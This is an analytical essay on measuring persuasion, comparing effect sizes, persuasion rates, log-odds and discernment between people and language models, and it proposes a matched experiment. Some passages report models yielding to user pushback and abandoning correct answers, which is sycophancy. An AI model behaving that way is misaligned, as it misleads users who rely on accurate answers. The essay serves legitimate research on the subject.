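Researchers often report persuasion effects on people in standard deviations. For example, the open conversation about basic income that Velez and colleagues tested had an effect of 0.36. The same calculation works on a model's ratings from answering one question a hundred times, but the standard deviation in a human survey mainly measures how much people differ from each other, while in repeated runs of one model it measures how much that model's answers vary at random. The model's standard deviation is often far smaller, so dividing the same change in ratings by it gives a larger effect.

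### Two kinds of spread

The standard deviation used for an effect size is the spread of the ratings within each group. In a survey, every rating comes from a different person. Some people strongly support a policy and others strongly oppose it, and most of the spread reflects this disagreement. The rest is random variation, since someone who answers 60 today might answer 65 tomorrow. The two parts add up as squares:

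(total spread)² = (differences between people)² + (random variation within a person)²

If the total spread is 25 points and one person's answers vary by 10, the differences between people come to about 23.

A model that answers the same question in 100 fresh conversations is still one respondent, so the standard deviation of its answers doesn't include differences between people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) describes the variation between runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment".

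Suppose an argument moves both people's answers and a model's answers by 5 points. If the standard deviation is 25 points for people and 2.5 points for the model, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations for people and 2.0 for the model. The model looks ten times as persuadable, although both moved by the same number of points.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard the argument will give a higher rating than one who didn't 56% of the time. For two runs of the model, one with the argument and one without, the probability is 92%. The model's shift is therefore easy to distinguish from its usual randomness, but that doesn't make it large. The closest human equivalent would divide the shift by one person's random variation, giving 0.5 in this example. A survey that asks each question only once cannot measure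 that variation.

### Effects larger than any found in people

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) treated each conversation with GPT-4o as a participant. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin. In the main experiment, the ratings after favourable and critical essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the researchers told the model which essay to write, and by 4.2 when they said it could choose. They call these effects "enormous" and note that research on people does not find effects this large.

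Their pilot studies include averages on the original seven-point scale, which make it possible to separate the shift from the spread.

| What GPT-4o rated | Essays compared | Difference in scale points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's vision, with a choice of essay | Favourable and control | 2 | 0.48 |
| Putin's leadership, no choice | Favourable and critical | 39 | 4.4 |
| Putin's leadership, with a choice | Favourable and critical | 51 | 7.9 |
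| Putin's leadership style, with a choice | Favourable and critical | 54 | 10.4 |

In standard deviations, the 2-point difference in the first row is larger than the 12-point shift that Velez and colleagues found in people. The differences in the other rows are large on any measure, but the effect sizes exaggerate how much they vary from row to row. Offering a choice of essay increased the difference in leadership ratings by 29% in scale points but by 80% in standard deviations, because the ratings also became more uniform. Lehr and colleagues also tested the effect of choice on the ratings themselves, so their conclusion doesn't depend on comparing effect sizes. In the last row, all 50 conversations with a critical essay ended in a rating of 2 out of 7. If the conversations with a favourable essay had also all ended in the same rating as each other, the standard deviation would have been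 zero and the effect size undefined.

The temperature setting can change an effect size just as much. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology studies, on four models. They collected 1,000 responses from each model at each of several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effects were larger than 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. In the human data, no effect exceeded 2.0 in either the original studies or the replications.

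The effect of 21.6 came from GPT-4o, in a study of whether people think an executive caused a side effect intentionally. In another study, about how generous different gifts seem, the same questions produced an effect size in Qwen 2 7B of 15.7 at a temperature of 0.1, 1.8 at 0.5, 1.2 at 1.0 and 0.8 at 1.5.

In a simplified case, a model answers only 40 or 60. At a temperature of 1, it answers 60 in 10% of runs before an argument and in 90% afterwards. The software divides the log-odds of the two answers by the temperature, so a lower temperature makes the likelier answer even more likely.

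| Temperature | Shift in scale points | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 0.25 | 81 |

When the temperature falls from 1 to 0.25, the shift grows by a quarter and the effect size grows thirtyfold. Real models don't always follow this pattern, because the argument may not change the most likely answer. For Llama 3 8B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the effect in the study about the executive from 0.70 to 0.33.

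At low temperatures, a model's answers often don't vary. For Mistral 7B at temperature 0.1, Saynova and colleagues could not calculate an effect size for 9 of the 14 studies, mostly because the answers were identical. They counted such cases as failed replications. Under that rule, a model that went from always answering 40 to always answering 60 could count as showing no effect.

### How much of the human spread repeated runs recover

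Some models vary much more than others from run to run. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that gives people and models the same psychology experiments, mostly on everyday reasoning. For each question, it compares how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs at a temperature of 1 with how much answers vary between people. The last column below applies the resulting percentages to a 5-point shift, assuming that people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and that the percentages hold for standard deviations.

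| Respondents | Share of human variability | Effect size of a 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus | 10% | 2.0 |

If shifts are measured in standard deviations, Claude Opus would look seven times as persuadable as GPT-5.2 after an identical shift. The more consistent a model's answers are, the more persuadable it looks, whereas most readers would take a larger effect to mean that the answers were less consistent.

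Raising the temperature may not give a model a more human spread of answers. Brousse and Radpour had 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B rate someone's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence containing "even" or "only", such as one saying that only Mike can bake a cake. People gave the "only" sentences an average of 4.31, while the model gave them a 5 in all 2,400 of its answers. Brousse and Radpour then tested some of the sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, and the model's answers remained highly stable. A higher temperature can make a model choose its less likely answers more often, but this has little effect if nearly all the probability is on one answer.

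Even when a higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied, they may not vary in the way people's do. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, asked three models for the first word that came to mind after each of 490 cue words, 100 times per cue. About 100 people had given an average of 38.4 different responses to each cue. Qwen 2.5 32B gave only 2.6, even at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 1, it answered "sand" to "beach" every time, compared with 47% of people. Mistral 7B came close to the human average, with 33.8 different responses at a temperature of 2, but its responses were much less typical of what people say. Raising the temperature to match the size of the human spread does not reproduce the differences of opinion behind it.

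### Dividing both shifts by the human spread

A simple fix is to divide by the human standard deviation for both people and models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) does this with personality questionnaires. GPT-4's scores on desirable traits rose by about 0.75 on the questionnaire's scale when a prompt contained 20 questions instead of one, which the study reports as 1.22 human standard deviations. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on such traits, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for people. Dividing by the model's own standard deviation would therefore at least double an effect size.

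Dividing both shifts by the human standard deviation shows how large the model's shift is relative to how much people disagree. On any one question, however, it cannot change the ratio between the two shifts, because both are divided by the same number. If a model moves three times as far as people in scale points, it also moves three times as far in human standard deviations.

The effect size also depends on whose standard deviation is used. A 5-point shift on immigration might be 0.13 standard deviations in a sample split between two opposing camps, where the standard deviation is 40 points, and 0.33 among members of one party, where it is 15 points. Lin (2025) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that comparing average scores requires evidence that the questionnaire measures the same thing in people and models. Dividing by the human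 standard deviation does not provide that evidence.

If nobody has asked people the question, a researcher could ask a model to predict how their answers would vary. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions matched the human distribution much better than its repeated runs did. But a model can predict disagreement among people without its own stance being uncertain, so the predicted spread is only an estimate of the human denominator.

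### Treating different models as the population

If each model counts as one respondent, the standard deviation measures differences between respondents, as it does in a survey. The effect size then measures how far persuasion moves models on average, relative to how much they disagree with each other. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) studied 50 models this way, though it looked at questionnaires rather than persuasion.

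It is hard to define the population of models. A pollster can sample British adults from a known group, but there is no equivalent list of models. Ten versions of GPT would probably vary less than ten models from different companies, and it is unclear whether a model with a billion users should count the same as one that hardly anyone uses. The spread also depends on the instructions. When the prompts told the 50 models to simulate humans, the variance between them was about 61% lower than under neutral prompts. That makes the standard deviation about 37% lower, so the same shift would look 1.6 times as large.

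Most studies also test too few models to generalise. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8 to 12% of the time. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as describing only those models. The debates run by Geng and colleagues covered four models.

### Treating questions as the units

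A researcher interested in one model can instead ask it many questions and calculate its shift on each. Dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts shows how consistently the model moves across questions of that kind. The same average shift can therefore give very different effect sizes. Shifts of 4, 5 and 6 points on three questions average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, so the effect size is 5. Shifts of −15, 5 and 25 points also average 5, but their standard deviation is 20, so the effect size is 0.25.

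Using questions as units does solve a separate problem, which is how certain the average is. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent. *GYROval* gives a standard formula for the cost:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per question, and ρ is how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If a model answers 10 questions 100 times each and ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 90.1, so the 1,000 answers are about as informative as 11 independent ones. More runs make the estimate for those 10 questions more precise, as in the conformity test by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou. They add little information about how the model would answer an eleventh question.

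The questions also need to represent some wider set. Results from questions chosen because models disagree about them, like those in the debates, are weak evidence about questions on which models agree. Answers can also vary with the wording of the prompt, and even a hundred runs of one prompt miss this variation because they all share the same wording. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary on the Putin study, points out that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme ways.

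### Giving one model many personas

A model can also play many different people, or personas, each with a short description such as an age, occupation and political party. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) used personas as the units when measuring how far models' personality scores shift when the models are told to make a good impression. It divides the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas, so the result again depends on how consistent the shifts are as well as how large they are. Dividing by the spread of the personas' initial answers would be closer to the usual calculation for humans. Either way, the figure measures how much the model's simulated people shift, and the model's own stance might shift much more or much less.

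Simulated people's answers often lack a realistic spread as well. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared simulated people with respondents to a 2020 survey of American voters. On questions such as racial diversity and drug addiction, nearly all the people simulated by GPT-4.1-mini chose the same option, while real respondents were divided among several. Answers simulated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead fell at both extremes, with too few in the middle.

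Better personas could make a model's answers vary as much as people's do, but the answers could still shift quite differently in response to an argument. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) compared three models' simulations with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the experiment's effects, and choosing models and prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate.

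## Measures that could put both on one scale

A standard deviation means different things for people and for a model, so a common scale needs a different measure. There are six main candidates, and one invented experiment can illustrate most of them. Suppose the targets, either 1,000 people or 1,000 runs of one model, all start out opposed to a policy. After a conversation about something unrelated, they rate the policy 28 out of 100 on average, and 10% support it. After a persuasive conversation, the average is 46 and 40% support it.

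### Points and flips, minus the control group's

The simplest measure is movement in scale points, minus the movement in the control group:

net shift = (after − before, persuaded group) − (after − before, control group)

If both groups start at the same average, the net shift in the example is 46 − 28, or 18 points. Experiments on people already report net shifts, which don't depend on how widely the answers spread. But this measure counts all points equally, whether or not they take a target across the midpoint. Comparing models with people this way also requires a rating of 70 to mean about the same from both. Labeling several of the numbers in words, as many surveys do, makes that assumption safer.

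A flip rate can have the same correction:

net flip rate = share who flip after persuasion − share who flip in the control group

Both shares cover only targets who began opposed. In the example the result is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points.

The best figure of this kind for humans is the 48% of opponents who supported a policy after talking to an AI system. That figure includes spontaneous flips. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also report that AI systems converted 16.5 percentage points more opponents than human persuaders did. Spontaneous flips should be equally common in both groups, so they do not affect this difference. If the human persuaders did not make opponents less likely to switch, the AI systems' net flip rate was between 16.5% and 48%. GPT-5's 54.7% has no such lower limit, because its debates had no comparison group. Even a net flip rate depends on how many targets start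 close to the border between the sides.

### The share of the unconvinced who are won over

Economists often use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used it to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. The formula is:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, and e_T and e_C are the shares that receive the message. The last term, y₀, is the share that would have done it with no message. Researchers who cannot observe y₀ use y_C instead.

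In one of DellaVigna and Gentzkow's examples, mailers encouraging people to vote raise turnout by only one percentage point, because only 10% of the group receives a mailer and 80% would vote anyway. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, which means the mailers persuade half of the recipients who would not otherwise vote.

Real studies show the same contrast. The Republican share of the presidential vote was about 0.4 percentage points higher where cable networks carried Fox News. Carrying the channel added only 3.7% of people to its audience, so the estimated persuasion rate is 11.6%, after some extra steps that vote shares require. Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven raised turnout by 2.4 points, which gives a rate of 15.6%. The 2016 advertisements shifted voting intentions by 0.7 points, and nearly everyone in the treatment group saw them. If half the viewers did not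 already support the favoured candidate, the persuasion rate was about 1.4%. Low exposure therefore explains some of the small effects found in people, but not the small effect of these advertisements.

In a conversation experiment, everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, so the formula reduces to (y_T − y_C) / (1 − y_C). In the invented example, this is 30/90, or 33%.

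Among Jeong and colleagues' agents, GPT-4.1-nano changed its stance in 80.1% of runs without a persuasion tactic and 89.0% with one. For Mistral Nemo, the figures were 38.3% and 48.2%. The net flip rates are almost the same, at 9 and 10 percentage points, but the persuasion rates are 45% and 16%. The persuasion rate divides the net flip rate by the share of runs that kept their stance without a tactic, which was 19.9% for GPT-4.1-nano and 61.7% for Mistral Nemo.

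The third model in that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its stance less often with a tactic (72.5%) than without one (87.2%). Its persuasion rate is −115%, which cannot be a share of anything. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, explain why such results can occur. They define the true persuasion rate as:

θ = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

Y(1) is what a person does after receiving the message, and Y(0) is what the same person does without it. A value of 1 means the person takes the action the persuader wants. The simple formula equals θ only if the message deters nobody from that action. If it persuades some people and deters others, the formula understates how many it persuaded.

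Jun and Lee also show that the usual approximation can exceed 100% when only some people receive a message. Suppose a mailer reaches 10% of people, all of them habitual non-voters, and half of them vote because of it. Turnout rises by 5 points, and the formula gives 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 250%, although the true rate is 50%. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that 80% of the recipients would have voted anyway, as in the population as a whole. Experiments on models avoid this problem because the researcher puts the message directly into the context.

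Jun and Lee's later paper, *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), distinguishes this forward rate from a backward rate, which is the share of people who acted who would not have done so without persuasion. In the invented example, 40% support the policy after persuasion and 10% would have supported it anyway, so the backward rate is 30/40, or 75%. For a flip rate like GPT-5's, the backward rate would be the share of flips that the debate caused.

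### Change in log-odds

Another option is to compare log-odds, which *BASIL* used to measure sycophancy:

change = ln[p_T / (1 − p_T)] − ln[p_C / (1 − p_C)]

In log-odds, going from 10% support to 40% is a change of 1.8. This measure is attractive because, under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should shift a rational target's log-odds by the same amount wherever the target starts. A change of 1 takes a target from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. In percentage points, the undecided target would look the most persuadable, even though all three responded equally to the evidence.

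Researchers can estimate a model's probabilities from its output or from repeated runs. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) comes close to this approach. It reports how much a model's likelihood of taking an action changes and how often its decision reverses. Both figures rose slightly as conversations grew longer. Two of the eight models reversed their original choice in almost half of the ambiguous scenarios.

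Log-odds are harder to measure in people because a survey normally gets one answer from each person, so researchers can calculate them only for the group. Suppose half of a group has a 10% chance of supporting a policy and the other half has a 90% chance, and an argument shifts everyone's log-odds by 1. Support rises to 23% in the first half and 96% in the second, so overall support rises from 50% to 60%. The group's log-odds rise by only 0.39. A single model that starts at 50% and shifts by 1 would go to 73%, and researchers would measure the full shift. The model would look about two and a half times as persuadable as the people, only because the people disagreed with each other.

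Log-odds are also infinite at 0% and 100%, and models often give the same answer every time. GPT-6 Sol never preferred "anxiety" to "dread" when it answered alone, so its starting log-odds are infinite.

### The share of the remaining distance

Bozdag and colleagues measure how much of the available distance a target covers. On a 0 to 100 scale, their formula becomes:

- (after − before) / (100 − before), if the target moves towards the persuader's side
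- (after − before) / before, if it moves away

A shift can be measured as a share of the distance left to the top of the scale, which corrects for the limited room to move among targets that already agree. On a 100-point scale, a target that goes from 80 to 90 has covered half of the remaining distance, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has covered an eighth.

But the two denominators create a bias. On the five-point scale that Bozdag and colleagues used, suppose a target starts at 2 and moves up or down one step at random. Moving up scores +1/3 and moving down scores −1, so the average is −1/3. For a target that starts at 4, the average is +1/3. Random movement therefore looks like resistance in targets who start opposed and like persuasion in those who start in favour.

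Dividing the net shift by the average remaining distance is safer, and gives 18/72, or 25%, in the invented example. It also allows a rough comparison when the exact starting positions are unknown. In the UK experiments, people who initially disagreed with a policy had between 50 and 100 points left to cover, so their average shift of 15.2 points was 15 to 30% of the distance. Under the same limits, GPT-5's 29.2-point shift in debate was 29 to 58%.

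### Sound and unsound arguments

None of the measures so far distinguishes a target that is open to good reasons from one that is gullible. For that, researchers need to know how often the target accepts arguments of each kind:

discernment = share of sound arguments accepted − share of unsound arguments accepted

Factual questions allow a rough version, which treats arguments for the right answer as sound. The table uses results from earlier sections. For the paid quiz takers, the first two columns of figures are persuasion rates. For example, Claude's arguments for the right answer raised accuracy from 70.2% to 82.4%, which is 41% of the possible improvement.

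| Target and persuader | Moved to the right answer | Moved to a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid quiz takers, Claude | 41% | 22% | 19 |
| Paid quiz takers, another person | 26% | 11% | 15 |
| People 90% confident in their answer, AI | 77% | 60% | 17 |
| People 50% confident in their answer, AI | 83% | 82% | 1 |
| Two small models, pushback from a user | 12.5% and 14.0% | 41.8% and 43.1% | −29 |

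The last row is not a fair comparison of people and models, because the models' users gave no better reasons when they were right than when they were wrong.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models on difficult exam questions, trying to persuade them both toward and away from correct answers. GPT-4o resisted misleading persuasion best, but it kept its correct stance in only 27.32% of cases after three turns.

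The forum study by Chen and colleagues already contains a discernment score in the form of Cohen's kappa. Because exactly half of the replies had changed the poster's mind, kappa equals the share of successful replies that a model accepted minus the share of unsuccessful replies it accepted. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 is therefore a difference of 17.8 percentage points. But a reply that persuaded one forum user may not be sound, so this figure measures agreement with people more than good judgement.

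On moral and political questions, somebody has to decide which arguments are sound, and people who disagree about the issue will often disagree about that too. One partial solution is to damage an argument in a way anyone can recognise, for instance by replacing its statistics with invented ones or removing a step in the reasoning. The difference between how often a target accepts sound arguments and how often it accepts flawed ones also has to be reported with both rates, because a target that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both score zero.

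### The comparison in scale points

Most of these measures are not yet available for both people and models. Tests of models often record only whether a model reverses its stance. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used yes-or-no questions and left rating scales to future work. Movement on a 0 to 100 scale is the only measure reported in large studies of both people and models.

The model figures below come from the experiments by Geng and colleagues. Each range covers two-sided debate and the five one-sided persuasion techniques.

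| Target | Persuasion | Movement in points | Control group subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2016 campaign advertisement | 1.2 | Yes |
| People | Newspaper op-ed | 7 to 15 | Yes |
| People | Conversation with an AI system | 9 to 13 | Yes |
| People who initially disagreed | Conversation with an AI system | 15.2 | Yes |
| People who initially disagreed | The most persuasive AI conversations | 26.5 | Yes |
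| GPT-OSS-120B | Conversation with another model | 9 to 13 | No |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Conversation with another model | 14 to 20 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Conversation with another model | 17 to 25 | No |
| GPT-5 | Conversation with another model | 27 to 36 | No |

GPT-OSS-120B moved about as far as people do when they discuss a policy with an AI system. Claude 4 Sonnet's range includes the average for people who initially disagreed. Only GPT-5 moved further than people did in any row, and the low end of its range, 27.0 points, is half a point above the 26.5 points that people moved in the most persuasive conversations.

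Dividing the two figures that opened the comparison, 54.7% and 1.2 points, would make GPT-5 about 46 times as persuadable as people. In scale points, the ratio is 29.2 to 15.2, or about two to one, when both are persuaded through conversation and only people who initially disagreed are counted. When the best condition for each is used, the ratio is 35.6 to 26.5, or about 1.3 to one.

The 15.2 points come from a single set of experiments in one country, but other human results are similar. In the study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory, and so disagreed with the AI, moved by about 16 points. In the 84 conversations with GPT-5 that Moore and colleagues sorted by how ratings changed, people moved about 23 points on average, before subtracting any change in a control group. Moore and colleagues also found that persuasive dialogues moved people further than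 control dialogues in both text and speech, though only 24 people took part by speech.

### What still biases the comparison

The missing control groups probably make the models look more persuadable than they are. The best indication of how much comes from Bozdag and colleagues, who asked five models to rate their agreement with the same claims five times and compared the average rating with the score each model gave at the start of a persuasive conversation. The two differed by 8 to 13 points out of 100 for four of the models and by 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

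Those gaps are as large as many persuasion effects. Randomness doesn't explain them for the four steadier models, whose repeated answers typically varied by only one to three points. The researchers probably asked the question somewhat differently in the two settings. The gaps are given without direction, so many would cancel out in an average that counted increases and decreases separately. But if spontaneous movement added even 10 points to GPT-5's figure in debate, the shift due to persuasion would be about 19 points, not far above the human 15.2.

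Geng and colleagues count any drift towards 50 as successful persuasion, so movement towards the middle also raises the model figures. In Ko and Geiping's debates, several models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they had to defend.

People's answers drift as well, particularly if researchers select people with strong initial views, since some of them gave an unusually extreme answer the first time. The effect seems to be small within one session. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with a language model, the control group's first and second answers correlated at 0.94. If the answers were equally spread out both times, someone who started 30 points below the average would be expected to move 6% of the way back, or about 2 points. In the human experiments, comparing with the control group removes this drift anyway.

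Choosing questions on which models disagree also pushes the model figures up, as explained earlier. The human experiments also tended to use questions that left room for persuasion. For their first set of ten issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support so that attitudes could move in either direction. In the later contest, the elite debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best. But moderate support across the country doesn't mean individuals are undecided, so this selection probably had less effect.

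Including people who already agree lowers the human averages. Removing them raises the figure from 9.4 to 15.2 points, the largest correction supported by direct evidence. Similarly, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial support was fairly low (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those whose support was fairly high (at the 75th). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the lead may be smaller in the second group partly because those people had less room to move.

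The amount of persuasion each group received explains much of the difference between models and advertisement viewers, but little of the difference between models and people in conversation. The models talked for ten rounds and the people for six or seven turns, and in both cases stated views shifted mostly early on. When Jiang and colleagues tracked both sides of the same debates, people and GPT-4o both changed stance less often as the conversation went on, and the decline was steeper for people. After about 20 turns, neither changed much.

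All five biases make the gap between people and models look larger than it is. Experimenter demand may make it look smaller by adding a few points to the human figures.

### A matched experiment

A better comparison would put people and models through the same experiment. It might use 100 questions, drawn at random from a large pool of policies and moral dilemmas, so that nobody selects them for how people or models answer. Each target would rate a claim from 0 to 100, choose a side, have a conversation in text, and then answer again. One model would play the persuader throughout, with the same instructions and the same limit on length. Each target would get one of three conversations at random:

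- The persuader argues for the claim.
- The persuader argues against the claim.
- The persuader chats about something unrelated, such as travel.

The average shift towards the persuader's side is half the difference between the final ratings in the first two groups. Drift towards the middle cannot inflate this figure, because the calculation doesn't use the first rating. The travel group would show how often targets switch sides on their own. It would also show whether arguing for a claim works better than arguing against it, as it did with some of the prompted models that Moore and colleagues tested.

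The control conversation has to avoid the topic being tested. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a model not instructed to take a side still moved opinions by 0.37 units compared with the control group, while the strongest persuasive condition moved them by 0.96. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compares the influence of AI models with that of deliberative polls, had a randomly chosen quarter of participants talk to the chatbot about travel instead. Half of its topics concern AI chatbots, so simply using one might have changed people's views.

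With 20 people per group for each question, the experiment would need 6,000 people, less than a tenth of the number in the largest study of AI persuasion. If people's final ratings typically varied by 15 points after adjusting for their initial ratings, the average difference between a persuaded group and the control group would have a standard error of about half a point. The choice of questions would add more uncertainty. If the gap between a model's shift and the human shift varied by 20 points from question to question, the average gap would have a standard error of at least 2 points, however many people or model runs the researchers added.

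Each model would answer every question perhaps 20 times for each type of conversation. The researchers could copy a model's first answer into all three conversations so that they start from the same point. That answer should stay in the context, because people remember what they said a few minutes ago and because Gemma changed its answer far more often when it could not see its first one. The final question should also restate the claim in full. In Bozdag and colleagues' conversations about misinformation, targets often seemed persuaded, but their agreement fell when the last question reminded them of the original claim. In some cases the target had persuaded the persuader and was reporting agreement with its own position.

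A back-and-forth conversation can't be identical for everyone, because the persuader responds to what the target says. A fourth group could read a fixed 200-word argument instead, so that people and models would get exactly the same message. To provide the discernment score, the study could add factual questions and randomly assign the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

The experiment should include at least ten models from different developers and report each one separately. It also needs a rule for refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of how persuasive models are and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the rankings from the eight reliable tests had an average correlation of only 0.25. Refusals reduced the agreement between tests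 by about a quarter, because a model that declined to persuade scored zero. The models being persuaded can also refuse, by declining to rate a dilemma or continue a conversation. Counting this as "no change" would make a cautious model look firm in its views, so refusals should have their own column, as should dropouts among human participants.

Finally, people should answer again a month later. For models, the delay makes no difference, so the equivalent is to change what remains in the context. Researchers could continue the same conversation through several unrelated tasks before asking again, or start a new conversation with either the full transcript or a short summary saved in memory. Each version needs its own control, with the travel chat in place of the argument, because the unrelated tasks or the memory feature might also affect the answer.
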